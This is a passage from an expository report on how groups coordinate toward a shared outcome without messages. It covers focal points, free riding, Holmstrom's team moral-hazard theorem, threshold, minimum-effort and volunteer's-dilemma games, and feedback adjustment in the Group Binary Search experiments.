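# Coordination Without Communication Among Agents Who Share an Outcome

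## Many contributors, one result and no messages

Coordination without communication occurs when members of a group work towards a shared outcome without exchanging messages about it. One example is neighbours who each maintain their own stretch of a flood bank and never discuss the work. Another is programmers who each maintain one part of a large system and learn how careful the others have been only from how often the system fails. Researchers call the members agents or players, whether they are people, firms or computer programs. Most of the theory comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose consequences depend on what others choose.

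The basic model has few parts. Each of n agents chooses a contribution, which may be effort, money or time, and usually pays a cost for it. The contributions together produce a single shared result, often with some luck mixed in, and that result affects everyone in the group. An agent's payoff is the benefit it draws from the result minus the cost of its own contribution. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, wrote the model down for two agents who keep a computer system running. The expected payoff of agent i is

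$$P(F(x_1, x_2))\,v_i - c_i x_i$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two efforts, and $F$ combines them into one number. $P$ turns that number into the probability that the system works, $v_i$ is the value of a working system to agent i, and $c_i$ is agent i's cost per unit of effort.

Such a group can fail in two ways. Its members may all want the same thing but choose actions that do not fit together, or each may want the result but prefer that the others do the work. People often confuse these problems, although a remedy for one may not help with the other.

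### Choosing actions that fit

In a common-interest game all players receive the same payoff, so nobody has a reason to shirk or mislead. The only difficulty is choosing compatible actions. The standard illustration, from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), is a couple who lose each other in a department store and have no agreed meeting place. The wife will go where she expects her husband to go, which depends on where he expects her to go, and so on without end. Working out where she would go if she were alone therefore does not help him. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. Schelling used the term tacit coordination for people matching or complementing each other's actions without messages or agreement. The option their expectations converge on is called a focal point.

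People are fairly good at this. Schelling gave a set of puzzles to acquaintances and others, a sample he described as unscientific. When asked to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. Two people drawn at random from that group would match about three times in four, compared with one time in two if they each tossed a coin. When asked to tick the same square as a partner out of sixteen, 24 of 41 people ticked the upper left corner. When asked to meet a stranger in New York with no set place or time, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

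A focal point has to be conspicuous, but being the only one of its kind may matter more. On a map with one house and many crossroads, eleven of Schelling's respondents chose the house and so met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one. Which place becomes a focal point also depends on who is choosing. Schelling suspected that Grand Central was so popular because he had asked people in New Haven, Connecticut. Respondents had only one attempt at each puzzle and saw no results beforehand, so there is little evidence here of how a group corrects a bad start.

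Agents can coordinate by doing different things. Goldstone, Andrade-Lotero and colleagues (2024), in *The Emergence of Specialized Roles Within Groups*, point out that models of group coordination have mostly dealt with alignment, such as driving on the same side of the road, whereas a kitchen works because the cooks take different stations. They suggest that roles emerge when each agent adjusts its behaviour to complement what it expects the others to do. They have studied this with laboratory tasks, including a number-guessing game called Group Binary Search.

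The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner built a general theory of the common-interest case in their 1972 book *Economic Theory of Teams*. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information. An example is a sales force whose members all want the firm to prosper but each know only their own customers. The theory covers who should decide what, who should know what, and which rule each member should then follow. Because it assumes that everyone wants the same outcome, it does not address the temptation to let others do the work.

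### Leaving the work to others

That temptation arises as soon as each agent bears the burden of its own effort. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) studies a version small enough to solve by hand. Two partners each choose an effort, and neither can observe the other's. Their enterprise succeeds with a probability equal to the sum of the two efforts, up to a maximum of one. Success is worth 1 to each partner and failure 0. An effort of $a$ lowers that partner's payoff by $qa^2$, where the constant $q$ measures how unpleasant the work is.

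Take $q = 2.5$. If both partners put in 0.4, the enterprise succeeds 80% of the time, each bears a cost of 0.4, and each can expect 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. No other pair of equal efforts gives them more. If one partner drops to 0.2 while the other stays at 0.4, the chance of success falls to 60%. The cost to the partner who cut back falls from 0.4 to 0.1, so that partner now expects 0.5, while the other expects only 0.2. Cutting back benefits that partner because both share the loss from a lower chance of success, but only the one who cut back saves effort. Benefiting from the shared result while contributing less than one's part is called free riding.

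The other partner has the same reason to cut its effort. Once both are at 0.2, the enterprise succeeds 40% of the time and each expects a payoff of 0.3. Neither can then do better alone, because the burden of a little more effort would outweigh the gain, and a little less effort would lose more than it saved. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own. An equilibrium can still be worse for everyone than another set of choices. Here both partners would rather be at 0.4 each, but neither can get them there by acting alone.

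The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists conditions under which people tend to hold back in this way. A member's gain depends mainly on what the others contribute, the member probably gives up more by contributing than they get back from their own contribution, and one member's decision has little effect on how much the others give. The last condition is the most open to change when a group meets repeatedly, because others may then react to a poor result.

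A single message ("meet me at the information booth") would solve the couple's problem, since neither has any reason to say one thing and do another. A partner in the other kind of game does have a reason, because one who announces an effort of 0.4 still gains by putting in 0.2.

Many real situations contain both difficulties, and one of Schelling's puzzles shows how they interact. Two people with incomes of \$100 and \$150 must together pay \$25 in tax. Each writes down a share without consulting the other. If the shares add up to at least \$25, both pay what they wrote; if they fall short, each pays the full \$25. Both would like to pay less, so each is tempted to free-ride. But two honest people can also fall short. An equal split of \$12.50 each looks obvious, and so does a split in proportion to income, \$10 and \$15. If the richer person chooses the equal split and the poorer one the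 proportional split, they offer a total of \$22.50 and both pay in full. To an outsider, this would look just like free riding.

### Four ways in which contributions combine

The strength of each difficulty depends heavily on the combining rule, the $F$ in Varian's formula. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three rules: the sum, the minimum (which he called "weakest-link") and the best single contribution ("best-shot"). Later work commonly adds a threshold rule, which *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) analysed.

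- Under the sum rule the result depends on $x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n$. When several people bail out a leaking boat, what counts is the total amount of water they throw over the side.
- Under the threshold rule the group succeeds if contributions reach a fixed target and otherwise gets nothing. Four people can push a stalled car over a kerb that three cannot.
- Under the minimum rule the result equals the smallest contribution. A flood bank protects the village only up to the height of its lowest stretch.
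- Under the best-single-contribution rule the result equals the largest one. If five guests photograph the same family group, everybody keeps the sharpest picture.

Many cases lie between these pure types. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction to the original article, gives a formula that covers some of them. The formula ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight, and adds them up. The result is the sum if every weight is one, and the minimum if the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the rest have zero. Weights that fall gradually from the smallest contribution to the largest describe a group in which the weakest member matters most but the others still count, as when the lowest stretch of a bank lets in most of the water and the next lowest lets in some.

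The rule also settles how often one agent's choice is decisive. A contributor is pivotal when its contribution decides whether the group succeeds. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, give the exact condition for a threshold game in which each of n players either contributes or does not, and the group needs k contributors. A player is pivotal if exactly k − 1 of the other n − 1 players contribute. With fewer, the player's contribution cannot rescue the group, and with more, the group does not need it. If every player contributes independently with probability $p$, the chance of being pivotal is

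$$\binom{n-1}{k-1}\,p^{\,k-1}(1-p)^{\,n-k}$$

With four players of whom two must contribute, the chance that a player is pivotal peaks at about 0.44, when $p$ is one third. Most of the time, then, a player who switched its choice would change its own contribution but not the group's result. When one contributor is enough (k = 1), the game is called the volunteer's dilemma, and a player is pivotal only if nobody else contributes.

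In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) derived that people should free ride least when the smallest contribution determines the result and most when the largest one does. Their experiments with people supported this.

### What silence leaves

"No communication" means that the agents cannot send messages, so they cannot make promises or threats, bargain, or appoint a leader. They still normally know the rules, they may share habits and a culture that supply focal points, and in a repeated game they see how the last round turned out.

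Agents who cannot talk may still see what the others do. Two drivers merging at a junction, for example, exchange no words but watch each other's moves. Under result-only feedback, agents see the shared result, or a signal of it, but not each other's contributions. In the repeated game of Radner and colleagues, a partner knows only its own past efforts and the past successes and failures at each date. *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting* (Radner, 1986) mentions output, profit and price as results that everyone can observe while individual actions stay hidden.

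The result therefore gives each agent some evidence about the others, and the quality of that evidence depends on the combining rule. Suppose luck plays no part. Under the sum rule, an agent can subtract its own contribution from the total. In a group of two, the remainder is exactly what the other agent gave, but in a group of ten it is only the combined contribution of the other nine. Under the minimum rule, an agent that gave 7 and sees a result of 4 knows that the lowest contribution was 4, but not who gave it or how many did. In a threshold game, success shows only that enough agents contributed, so a member can stop contributing unnoticed as long as the group has contributions to spare.

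Luck makes it harder to infer a partner's effort from the result. In the partnership with $q = 2.5$, two partners who both put in 0.4 fail one time in five. If one of them has slipped to 0.2, they fail two times in five. A single failure therefore doubles the odds that the other partner has slackened, which is grounds for suspicion but not proof.

*Feedback in voluntary contribution mechanisms* (2001) reports that teams contributed the same amount on average whether participants learned what each teammate had contributed or only the team's total. Contributions varied significantly more across teams whose members saw individual contributions, so the extra information seems to have raised contributions in some teams and lowered them in others. The experiment directly tested a 1972 argument by the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz that detecting individual effort, rather than the group's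 total, reduces shirking. One experiment is limited evidence, but this one counts against the assumption that hidden contributions must be low.

In the game where two of the four players must contribute, suppose each player values success at more than the cost of contributing. It is a Nash equilibrium for nobody to contribute, because a lone volunteer would bear the cost and achieve nothing. It is also an equilibrium for exactly two to contribute, because the group would fail if either stopped, and a third contributor would only add to the cost. There are six possible pairs, and the players cannot tell each other which pair it should be. How does such an arrangement form among agents who cannot propose it to each other? And what makes it fail later, when its members can see that the result has got worse but not who caused it?

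## When it pays an individual to contribute

Agents who cannot make promises will keep to an arrangement only if each prefers its own part in it, given what the others do. In a game played once, that preference depends on the burden of contributing and how much the contribution raises the agent's own benefit from the shared result. A unit of effort may be equally burdensome under every combining rule, but its effect on the result varies widely. Bailing a bucket of water out of a leaking boat always helps a little, whereas taking a fifth photograph of the same family group usually adds nothing.

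### Sharing out a sum

Take n agents whose efforts add up to the group's output. Each receives an equal share, and an effort of $e$ costs $e^2/2$, so every further bit of effort is more of a burden than the last. Agent i's payoff is

$$\frac{e_1+e_2+\dots+e_n}{n}-\frac{e_i^2}{2}$$

Extra effort by agent i raises output one for one, at a marginal cost to the agent of $e_i$. The group therefore gains from more effort until each agent's effort reaches 1. But agent i receives only 1/n of the output it adds, so it stops at an effort of 1/n. With ten agents, efficient effort would produce a total output of 10 and leave each agent with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. In equilibrium, each agent's effort is 0.1, total output is 1, and each agent is left with 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.095.

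The problem in this example is hard to solve for two reasons. Total effort is 1 whatever the size of the group, because each new member adds 1/n and the others together cut back by the same amount. An agent's best effort also does not depend on what the others do, so trusting them more would not make it work harder.

Agents fall short by the same factor even when they don't divide the output. Suppose every agent enjoys the whole total, as villagers all enjoy the same flood bank. Each agent then puts in 1, however large the group is. But a unit of effort now benefits n people, so the efficient effort per agent rises to n, and ten agents produce 10 when they should produce 100.

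Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that under certain conditions no rule for sharing a group's output makes the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the theorem and fills some gaps in the proof. The theorem applies to two or more agents who care only about their pay and their own effort, and whose utility rises one for one with pay. Output rises smoothly with each agent's effort, without increasing returns, and does not depend on luck. Nobody can observe effort, so pay can depend only on total output. The sharing rule may be unequal or complicated, and may even fine people, but the payments must add up to exactly what the group produced, a requirement economists call budget balance.

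A smooth rule for sharing output among n agents cannot lead all of them to choose the efficient effort. An agent chooses that effort only if it receives the full value of whatever it adds, which means one more unit of pay for one more unit of output. Each extra unit of output would therefore require n units of pay, but only one is available.

Border calls this a "fake proof", because a group could choose a rule under which pay drops suddenly when output falls below the efficient level. The full proof also covers that case, and the ten-agent example shows how. Suppose output is 9.9 instead of 10. Any one of the ten could have caused this by cutting its effort from 1 to 0.9, which would have saved it 0.095. Since nobody knows who did it, the rule can deter every possible culprit only by cutting everyone's pay by at least 0.095. Total pay would then fall by at least 0.95. But output has fallen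 by only 0.1, and with a balanced budget total pay falls by exactly as much as output. For smaller and smaller cuts in effort, the required fall in total pay approaches ten times the fall in output.

Legros and Matthews (1993) found that many partnerships whose members choose from a finite list of efforts are exceptions and can be fully efficient with a balanced budget. One reason is that the output may then reveal who held back. If two partners can each either work or rest, and their work adds 3 and 5 to output, an output of 5 means that the first partner rested, and the agreement can fine that partner and pay the fine to the other. They also showed that even when effort can vary continuously, a large class of partnerships can get close to efficiency if one partner takes an inefficient action with a small probability. How close they can get depends on how much the partners can afford to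 lose.

### Paying only when the group meets its target

Holmstrom's remedy was to give up the balanced budget. If output reaches the efficient level, each agent receives more than the cost of its efficient effort. Otherwise, it receives nothing. In the example, each of the ten agents could receive 1 when output is at least 10. If the other nine put in 1, the last agent nets 0.5 by doing the same. If it puts in 0.9, it loses 0.405 because it bears the cost of its effort and receives no payment. If it puts in nothing, it ends up with zero. Holding back therefore leaves the agent worse off, because even a small shortfall means nobody is paid.

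The difficulty comes if the group misses the target. Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, doubts that agents on their own would throw away an output of 99 because they had promised 100. All of them would rather tear up the agreement and share what they have. The remedy therefore needs an outsider who keeps the forfeited output and so has a reason to insist on the agreement. Holmstrom concluded from this that firms which partly separate ownership from labour will have an advantage over partnerships whose members divide everything among themselves. But the outsider gains when the group fails and so, as Rasmusen (1987) pointed out in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, has an interest in making sure the group falls short.

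Rasmusen also proposed a way to keep the budget balanced. Holmstrom's theorem assumes that agents value each extra dollar equally and so do not mind risk. If they dislike risk, the group can punish a shortfall with a lottery. Under Rasmusen's "scapegoat" contract, one randomly chosen agent pays a fine, and the others share it and the output. Under his "massacre" contract, everyone pays the fine except one randomly chosen agent, who collects all the fines and the output.

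Suppose the fine is 20 and one of the ten agents puts in nothing, so that output is 9. Under the scapegoat contract, the shirker has a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 and otherwise receives about 3.2. Under the massacre contract, it has a nine-in-ten chance of losing 20 and otherwise receives 189. Both lotteries pay 0.9 on average, while working yields only 0.5 after the cost of effort. An agent indifferent to risk would therefore shirk, but a sufficiently cautious one would rather work than face either lottery.

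Rasmusen proved that the efficient efforts can be an equilibrium if the agents dislike risk enough or can afford large enough fines. He also proved, for identical agents, that the massacre contract succeeds whenever any contract with a balanced budget does, because no other contract exposes a shirker to as much risk. As with Holmstrom's remedy, agents may want to back out. After a shortfall and before the draw, all of them would prefer to cancel the lottery. Rasmusen suggested holding the draw after the agents have chosen their efforts but before anyone knows the output, when only an agent who has shirked has a reason to object.

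In laboratory experiments reported in *Productivity under Group Incentives*, Nalbantian and Schotter (1997) compared several ways of paying groups and found that schemes based on relative performance did better than schemes based on a target. A group's performance under one scheme also depended on its history under the previous one, which the one-shot theory leaves out.

### Reaching a threshold

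Holmstrom's pay scheme turns a sum into a threshold game. In other cases the threshold is part of the task. Say ten households need \$100 for a shared pump that is worth \$20 to each of them, and they lose what they paid if the total falls short. If each gives \$10, they get the pump and each is \$10 better off. A household that gave \$9 instead would save \$1 but lose a pump worth \$20 to it. If it gave nothing, it would end up with zero instead of the \$10 gain. Because the contributions exactly meet the target, no household gains by giving less, and giving more would be a waste.

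Nobody giving anything is also an equilibrium, as in the game where two of four players must contribute, because a household giving alone would have to pay the whole \$100 for a pump worth \$20 to it. Holmstrom's scheme has the same weakness, since an agent who expects the others to do nothing would have to put in an effort of 10, at a cost of 50, to earn a payment of 1.

If each dollar spent on gravel for a shared lane is worth 20 cents to each household, \$100 of gravel gives each household the same \$20 benefit as the pump. But a household that adds a dollar for gravel gets back only 20 cents, however much the others have given, so nobody contributes. The last dollar towards the pump is worth \$20 to the household that gives it, because without that dollar there is no pump. When the total exactly meets the target, every contributor is pivotal and would lose its whole benefit by giving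 less.

The incentive disappears once there is slack, which is the amount by which contributions exceed what success requires. If the households give \$11 each, any one could give up to \$10 less without losing the pump. Slack protects the pump if one household mistakenly pays a few dollars too little, but it also gives each household a reason to pay less.

The threshold also does not determine who pays what. Five households could give \$18 each and the other five \$2 each, and this would still be an equilibrium, since nobody pays more than the pump is worth to them. Any division of the \$100 is an equilibrium if no share exceeds \$20. The households have to choose the same division without discussing it, as in Schelling's tax puzzle.

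Uncertainty also weakens the incentive. Rasmusen's 2005 text shows that free riding returns if luck affects the result or if the agents do not know the exact target. A small cut in effort then makes failure only somewhat more likely. Suppose luck can add or remove up to 2 units of output in the ten-agent pay scheme, with every amount equally likely. If all ten agents put in 1, they reach the target of 10 half the time, and each has an expected payoff of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. An agent who cuts its effort to 0.25 lowers the chance of success only to 31% and raises its expected payoff to 0.28.

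A larger gap between the payments for success and failure would fix this. If each agent received 3 for success and paid a fine of 1 for failure, an effort of 1 would again be an agent's best reply to the same effort from the others. But the outsider would have to pay 30 after a success, when output averages only 11, and the agents would have to accept fines for bad luck.

Even when luck plays no part, an agent may be unsure what the others will do. In the earlier game, two of four players must contribute. If success is worth 1 to each player and contributing costs 0.3, a player gains from contributing when its chance of being pivotal is above 0.3. If it expects each of the others to contribute with the same probability $p$, then by the formula from Nöldeke and Peña, this happens when $p$ is between about 0.13 and 0.59. Below that range the player expects too little help, and above it the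 group will probably succeed without the player.

Players are indifferent at the two ends of the range, so each end gives another equilibrium, a mixed strategy in which everyone contributes at random with that probability. The group succeeds about 81% of the time at 0.59 and only about 9% at 0.13, although the players and payoffs are the same. If contributing cost more than 0.44, no value of $p$ would make it worthwhile.

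### Matching the lowest contribution

A plane can leave on time only when the pilots, baggage handlers, cleaners and fuel crew have all finished. The slowest crew sets the departure time, so the other crews gain nothing by hurrying. Economists call a game with this rule a minimum-effort game. *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, by Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, uses the plane example to introduce its experiments.

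The best-known version comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7. As Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, reports the payoffs, a player earns 20 cents for each unit of the group's minimum, pays 10 cents for each unit of its own effort, and receives a constant 60 cents:

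$$0.20 \times \min(e_1,\dots,e_n) - 0.10 \times e_i + 0.60$$

These are the payoffs, in dollars, for three of the seven efforts:

| Own effort | Lowest effort among the others: 7 | Lowest: 4 | Lowest: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Any effort level that all the players share is an equilibrium. If everyone is at 4, a player who moves up to 5 pays another 10 cents without raising the minimum, and one who moves down to 3 saves 10 cents but loses 20 because the minimum falls. The same holds at every level from 1 to 7, though all the players prefer a higher common effort. *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure* (Dong, Montero and Possajennikov, 2015) gives the general condition that a unit of the minimum must be worth more to a player than a unit of their own effort costs.

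Free riding is therefore not the problem here. When ten agents' efforts were added together, an agent gained by holding back, but a player who drops from 7 to 6 while everyone else stays at 7 loses 10 cents. Holmstrom's theorem does not apply either, and Legros and Matthews list the minimum rule among the exceptions. Suppose ten agents equally split an output of ten times their lowest effort, with the same cost of effort as before. If one agent cuts its effort from 1 to 0.9 while the others stay at 1, output falls by a full unit and the agent's share falls by 0.1. The agent saves only 0.095 in effort costs, so an equal split is enough to support the efficient effort of 1.

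What can keep effort low is doubt about the others. Suppose a player is deciding between 7 and 1 and expects each of the others to choose one or the other. Choosing 1 earns 70 cents for certain. Choosing 7 earns \$1.30 if all the others do so too, and 10 cents if even one does not. If $P$ is the probability that they all choose 7, high effort is the better bet when

$$1.30P + 0.10(1-P) > 0.70$$

which holds when $P$ is above one half.

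Whether high effort is worthwhile depends strongly on the size of the group. If each of the other players independently chooses 7 with probability 0.95, then $P = 0.95^{n-1}$. This is 0.513 in a group of 14, where high effort is worthwhile, but 0.488 in a group of 15, where it is not, even though the payoffs and each player's reliability are the same. In a group of two, each player needs to be only a little more than 50% sure of the other, while in a group of a hundred, each would need to be 99.3% sure of every other player.

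Groups in the original experiment had 14 to 16 members, and their effort fell towards the minimum. Crawford explains that if most people think high effort is a good bet in small groups and a poor one in large groups, they will act on that belief and so make it true.

Dong and colleagues also describe a criterion that doesn't depend on beliefs. It selects the highest effort if the number of players is less than the value of a unit of the minimum divided by the cost of a unit of effort, and the lowest effort if it is greater. In van Huyck and colleagues' game the ratio is 2, so the criterion selects the lowest effort for any group of three or more. This is much more pessimistic than the calculation with 0.95, under which high effort is still worthwhile in a group of fourteen. The experiments that Dong and colleagues cite tend to support the criterion, which suggests that people do not usually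 start out 95% sure of each other.

Assuming that players choose independently probably makes large groups look worse than they are. People who share a culture or a workplace may all be confident or all be cautious. In the extreme case, where the others all choose 7 or all choose 1, a player needs the same 50% confidence that they will choose 7 whether the group has two members or a hundred. Shared habits may therefore matter more in a large group than the reliability of its individual members.

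### Waiting for a volunteer

When only the largest contribution counts, contributors duplicate each other's efforts. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) studied the simplest case, in which one volunteer can provide the benefit for everybody. Let $U$ be the benefit to each player and $K$ the cost of volunteering, with $K$ smaller than $U$. A volunteer always gets $U - K$. A player who waits gets $U$ if somebody else volunteers and nothing otherwise.

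It is again an equilibrium for exactly enough players to contribute, which here means one. But there are n such equilibria, one for each possible volunteer, and each player prefers those in which someone else volunteers.

Identical players have no way to settle on one of these, and may instead choose at random. Let $q$ be the probability that a player waits. A player who waits goes without the benefit only if the other n − 1 players all wait as well, so waiting is worth $U(1-q^{\,n-1})$ on average. In equilibrium this must equal the $U - K$ that a volunteer gets, since otherwise everyone would choose the better option. Setting the two equal gives

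$$q=\left(\frac{K}{U}\right)^{\frac{1}{n-1}}$$

If each of $n$ players waits with probability $q$, the chance that nobody acts is $q^n$. When the cost of acting is half the benefit, two players each wait with probability 0.5, and nobody acts 25% of the time. With ten players, each waits with probability 0.93, and nobody acts 46% of the time. This chance approaches 50% as the group grows.

Adding possible volunteers makes failure more likely because each player is willing to volunteer only if there is a large enough chance that nobody else will. With these payoffs, that chance must be exactly one half, whether there is one other player or nine. Nine other players together are therefore no more likely to produce a volunteer than one other player is, and each player volunteers less often than it would in a pair.

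Players also gain nothing from randomising. Each expects $U - K$, which any of them could have secured by volunteering, as Diekmann noted. With $U$ = 100 and $K$ = 50, ten randomising players expect a total of 500, compared with 950 if they could agree on one volunteer.

People volunteer more often than the equilibrium predicts. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, gave versions of the game to 328 students at the University of Mannheim and analysed the answers of the 301 who understood the payoffs. When volunteering cost every player half the benefit, 39% of those in the two-player version chose to wait, compared with a predicted 50%. In the five-player version, 72% waited, compared with a predicted 84%. People waited more often in the larger group, as the theory predicts. If five players each wait with probability 0.72, nobody acts about 19% of the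 time. This is well below the 42% in equilibrium and slightly above the 15% implied for pairs.

The theory does much worse when acting is easier for some players than for others. In the randomising equilibrium, every player must be indifferent between acting and waiting. A player who can act more easily is indifferent only if the others are more likely to act, so that player acts less often than they do. If only one of three bystanders at a lake can swim, the theory strangely predicts that the swimmer is the least likely to jump in.

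Diekmann's students behaved much more sensibly in pairs. When volunteering cost one player 10 and the other 50, for a benefit of 100, only 5% of low-cost players waited for the other to volunteer, compared with 81% of high-cost players. In equilibrium, 50% and 10% would have waited. The difference in cost seems to have been a focal point that showed both players who should act.

The pattern was much less clear in groups of five, where Diekmann tested one player with a cost of 40 among four with a cost of 50. Of the students given the lower cost, 70% waited, hardly fewer than in the group with equal costs. Only 44% of those given the higher cost waited, although they knew that someone else could act at a lower cost. A small difference in cost evidently did not settle who should volunteer in a larger group. Each student made a single decision on paper, without real partners and without seeing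 a result, so the experiment measures the expectations that people bring to such a game and cannot show how they would learn from it.

### When an arrangement can form

For contributions that are all or nothing, one condition covers the threshold game, the volunteer's dilemma and the minimum-effort game. If success is worth $v$ to an agent and contributing costs it $c$, contributing pays when

$$\text{probability of being pivotal} > \frac{c}{v}$$

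An arrangement therefore needs at least as many agents with $c$ below $v$ as the task requires. Those agents must also hold the right expectations about each other, which can be much harder to achieve.

If a group of ten needs five contributors, and each player thinks the others are all equally likely to contribute, a player's chance of being pivotal is never more than 0.26, whatever that likelihood is. A player then loses by contributing if the cost is half the benefit. But if everyone expects the same five players to contribute, each of the five is certain to be pivotal, and no player gains by switching as long as the cost is below the benefit. The players are equally selfish in both cases, but in the first they have no shared idea of which of the 252 possible sets of five will contribute. A visible difference between the players may pick out one set, as it did for Diekmann's pairs.

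If all ten must contribute, it is clear who should, but each must be very confident that the others will. When contributions add up, expecting others to contribute gives an agent no more reason to do so itself. Each agent contributes until its own share of the extra output just covers the cost of producing it. In the ten-agent example, this was a tenth of the efficient effort. If every unit of effort, including the first, cost 0.5, the ten agents would contribute nothing, because each would get back only 0.1 per unit. To get more from them, someone has to change the payoffs, as Holmstrom's target does, or the agents have to meet again.

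## Adjusting to the result alone

Agents who meet repeatedly can use each result to adjust what they do next. This is easiest to study in a common-interest game, where the agents only have to work out who should change what, and by how much.

Group Binary Search, the number-guessing game mentioned earlier, isolates this problem. A computer picks a hidden target, and each player submits a number without seeing anyone else's. The computer adds the numbers and sends all players the same feedback. With numerical feedback, they learn the size of the error, such as "too low by 15". With directional feedback, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They choose again until the sum equals the target or they run out of rounds.

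Someone playing alone who learns that her number is 15 too low adds 15. In a group, the right change for each player depends on how everyone else will respond to the same message.

### How much a group should correct

Feedback control, the theory behind thermostats and autopilots, suggests a simple rule for this game. This report derives its version of the rule from the game's arithmetic, not from the experiments described below.

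Let $E_t$ be the error in round t, meaning the target minus the sum. Suppose that n players each correct the same fraction k of it. Each player then changes its number by $kE_t$, the sum changes by $nkE_t$, and the next error is

$$E_{t+1} = E_t - nkE_t = (1-nk)\,E_t$$

Each round therefore multiplies the error by 1 − nk. The error shrinks toward zero only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so nk must be between 0 and 2. If nk is 1, the group reaches the target in one round. If nk is between 0 and 1, the group approaches the target from one side, and if it is between 1 and 2, the group overshoots each time, but by less and less. At exactly 2, each overshoot is as large as the previous error, and above 2 the error grows.

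If three players each start at 20 and the target is 75, their sum is 15 too low. The table shows their sum in each round if one, two or all three correct the whole error while the rest keep their numbers.

| Players who correct the whole error | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60 | 75 | solved | | |
| Two | 60 | 90 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Three | 60 | 105 | 15 | 150 | 0 |

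When three players correct, the error doubles from 15 to 30 to 60. It would keep doubling if players could choose any number, but the usual rules allow only 0 to 50, so the sum ends up swinging between 150 and 0. Each player who moves has accurate information and changes their number in the right direction by exactly the size of the error, but they fail because the others do the same.

The players need not all react alike. If player i corrects a fraction $k_i$, then nk in the formula becomes the total

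$$g = k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_n$$

and the group converges when g lies between 0 and 2. Ten players who each correct a tenth of the error do as well as one who corrects all of it while nine do nothing.

In principle, the players can find the right total from the feedback alone. When the error goes from 15 too low to 30 too high, it has been multiplied by −2, so the total, g, must have been 3. If each player cuts the fraction it corrects to a third of what it was, g becomes 1, and each player takes 10 off its 35 to bring the sum to 75. Nobody needs to know the size of the group or anyone else's number, but the players must have been reacting steadily, and they must all draw the same conclusion at the same time. Directional feedback allows a cruder version. If the message switches from "too low" to "too high", g was above 1 and players should react less. If the message repeats, g was below 1.

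### Why holding still helps

A player who repeats its number adds nothing to g. In a large group, repeating can be the most useful thing a player does. If 17 players each correct a fifth of the error, g is 3.4 and the error more than doubles every round. If ten of them repeat their numbers instead, g falls to 1.4 and each round removes 60% of the error.

The 17 players could instead each correct a smaller fraction of the error, but this fails near the target because they must submit whole numbers. Suppose the group is 3 too low. An equal share of the error is less than a fifth of a point per player. If everybody rounds down, the group stays 3 too low, and if everybody adds 1, it ends up 14 too high. Each player could add 1 with probability 3/17, but exactly three would do so only about 25% of the time. If one player adds 3 and the other 16 keep their numbers the same, the group hits the target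 in the next round.

Relying on one adjuster is risky, however. Suppose a group of three has reached 75 with numbers of 35, 20 and 20, and then the player at 35, who was the only one adjusting, leaves. The sum drops to 40, and g drops to 0. The other two will stay 35 too low as long as they keep their previous roles. They can see that the error is not shrinking, but they can't tell which of them should correct it. If both try to correct all of it, they swing between 100 and 50. They face a volunteer's dilemma, except that volunteering requires no sacrifice and having two volunteers is as bad as having none.

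Spreading the corrections among several players protects a group against losing one of them. If five players each correct a fifth of the error and one leaves, g is still 0.8, and the other four remove 80% of the remaining error each round. Such a group may struggle to correct the last few points, while a group that depends on a single adjuster can correct them but may not survive losing that player. Gaining a member can also stop a group from converging. A group with a g of 1.8 converges, but if a newcomer corrects another 0.3 of the error, the total passes 2 and the group no longer settles.

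### How people solve it

In *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, Roberts and Goldstone (2011) had 106 Indiana University students play the game in 18 groups of 2 to 17. Targets lay between 51 and 100, and each player chose numbers from 0 to 50. Each group played ten games of up to 15 rounds, alternating between numerical and directional feedback. The students sat in one room but were not allowed to talk. They earned course credit rather than money, and could leave sooner if their group solved the games quickly.

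With numerical feedback, groups of two or three needed 4.3 rounds on average, groups of four to seven needed 8.7, and groups of ten or more needed 11.1. With directional feedback, the averages were 6.8, 9.8 and 12.0. A single person searching efficiently with directional feedback would need about 4.6 rounds, less than half the average for groups of ten or more.

Small groups needed about two and a half fewer rounds when they learned the size of the error, but large groups needed only about one fewer. A player who knows that the group is 34 too low still doesn't know what share of the 34 to take. The neatest solution is for everyone to take an equal share, with chance deciding who covers any remainder. Even when the error divided evenly, only about 15% of players in small groups took an equal share, and none did in large groups. In an experiment that Bavelas published in 1952, groups of five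 performed worse with numerical feedback, but Roberts and Goldstone doubt that this result would replicate.

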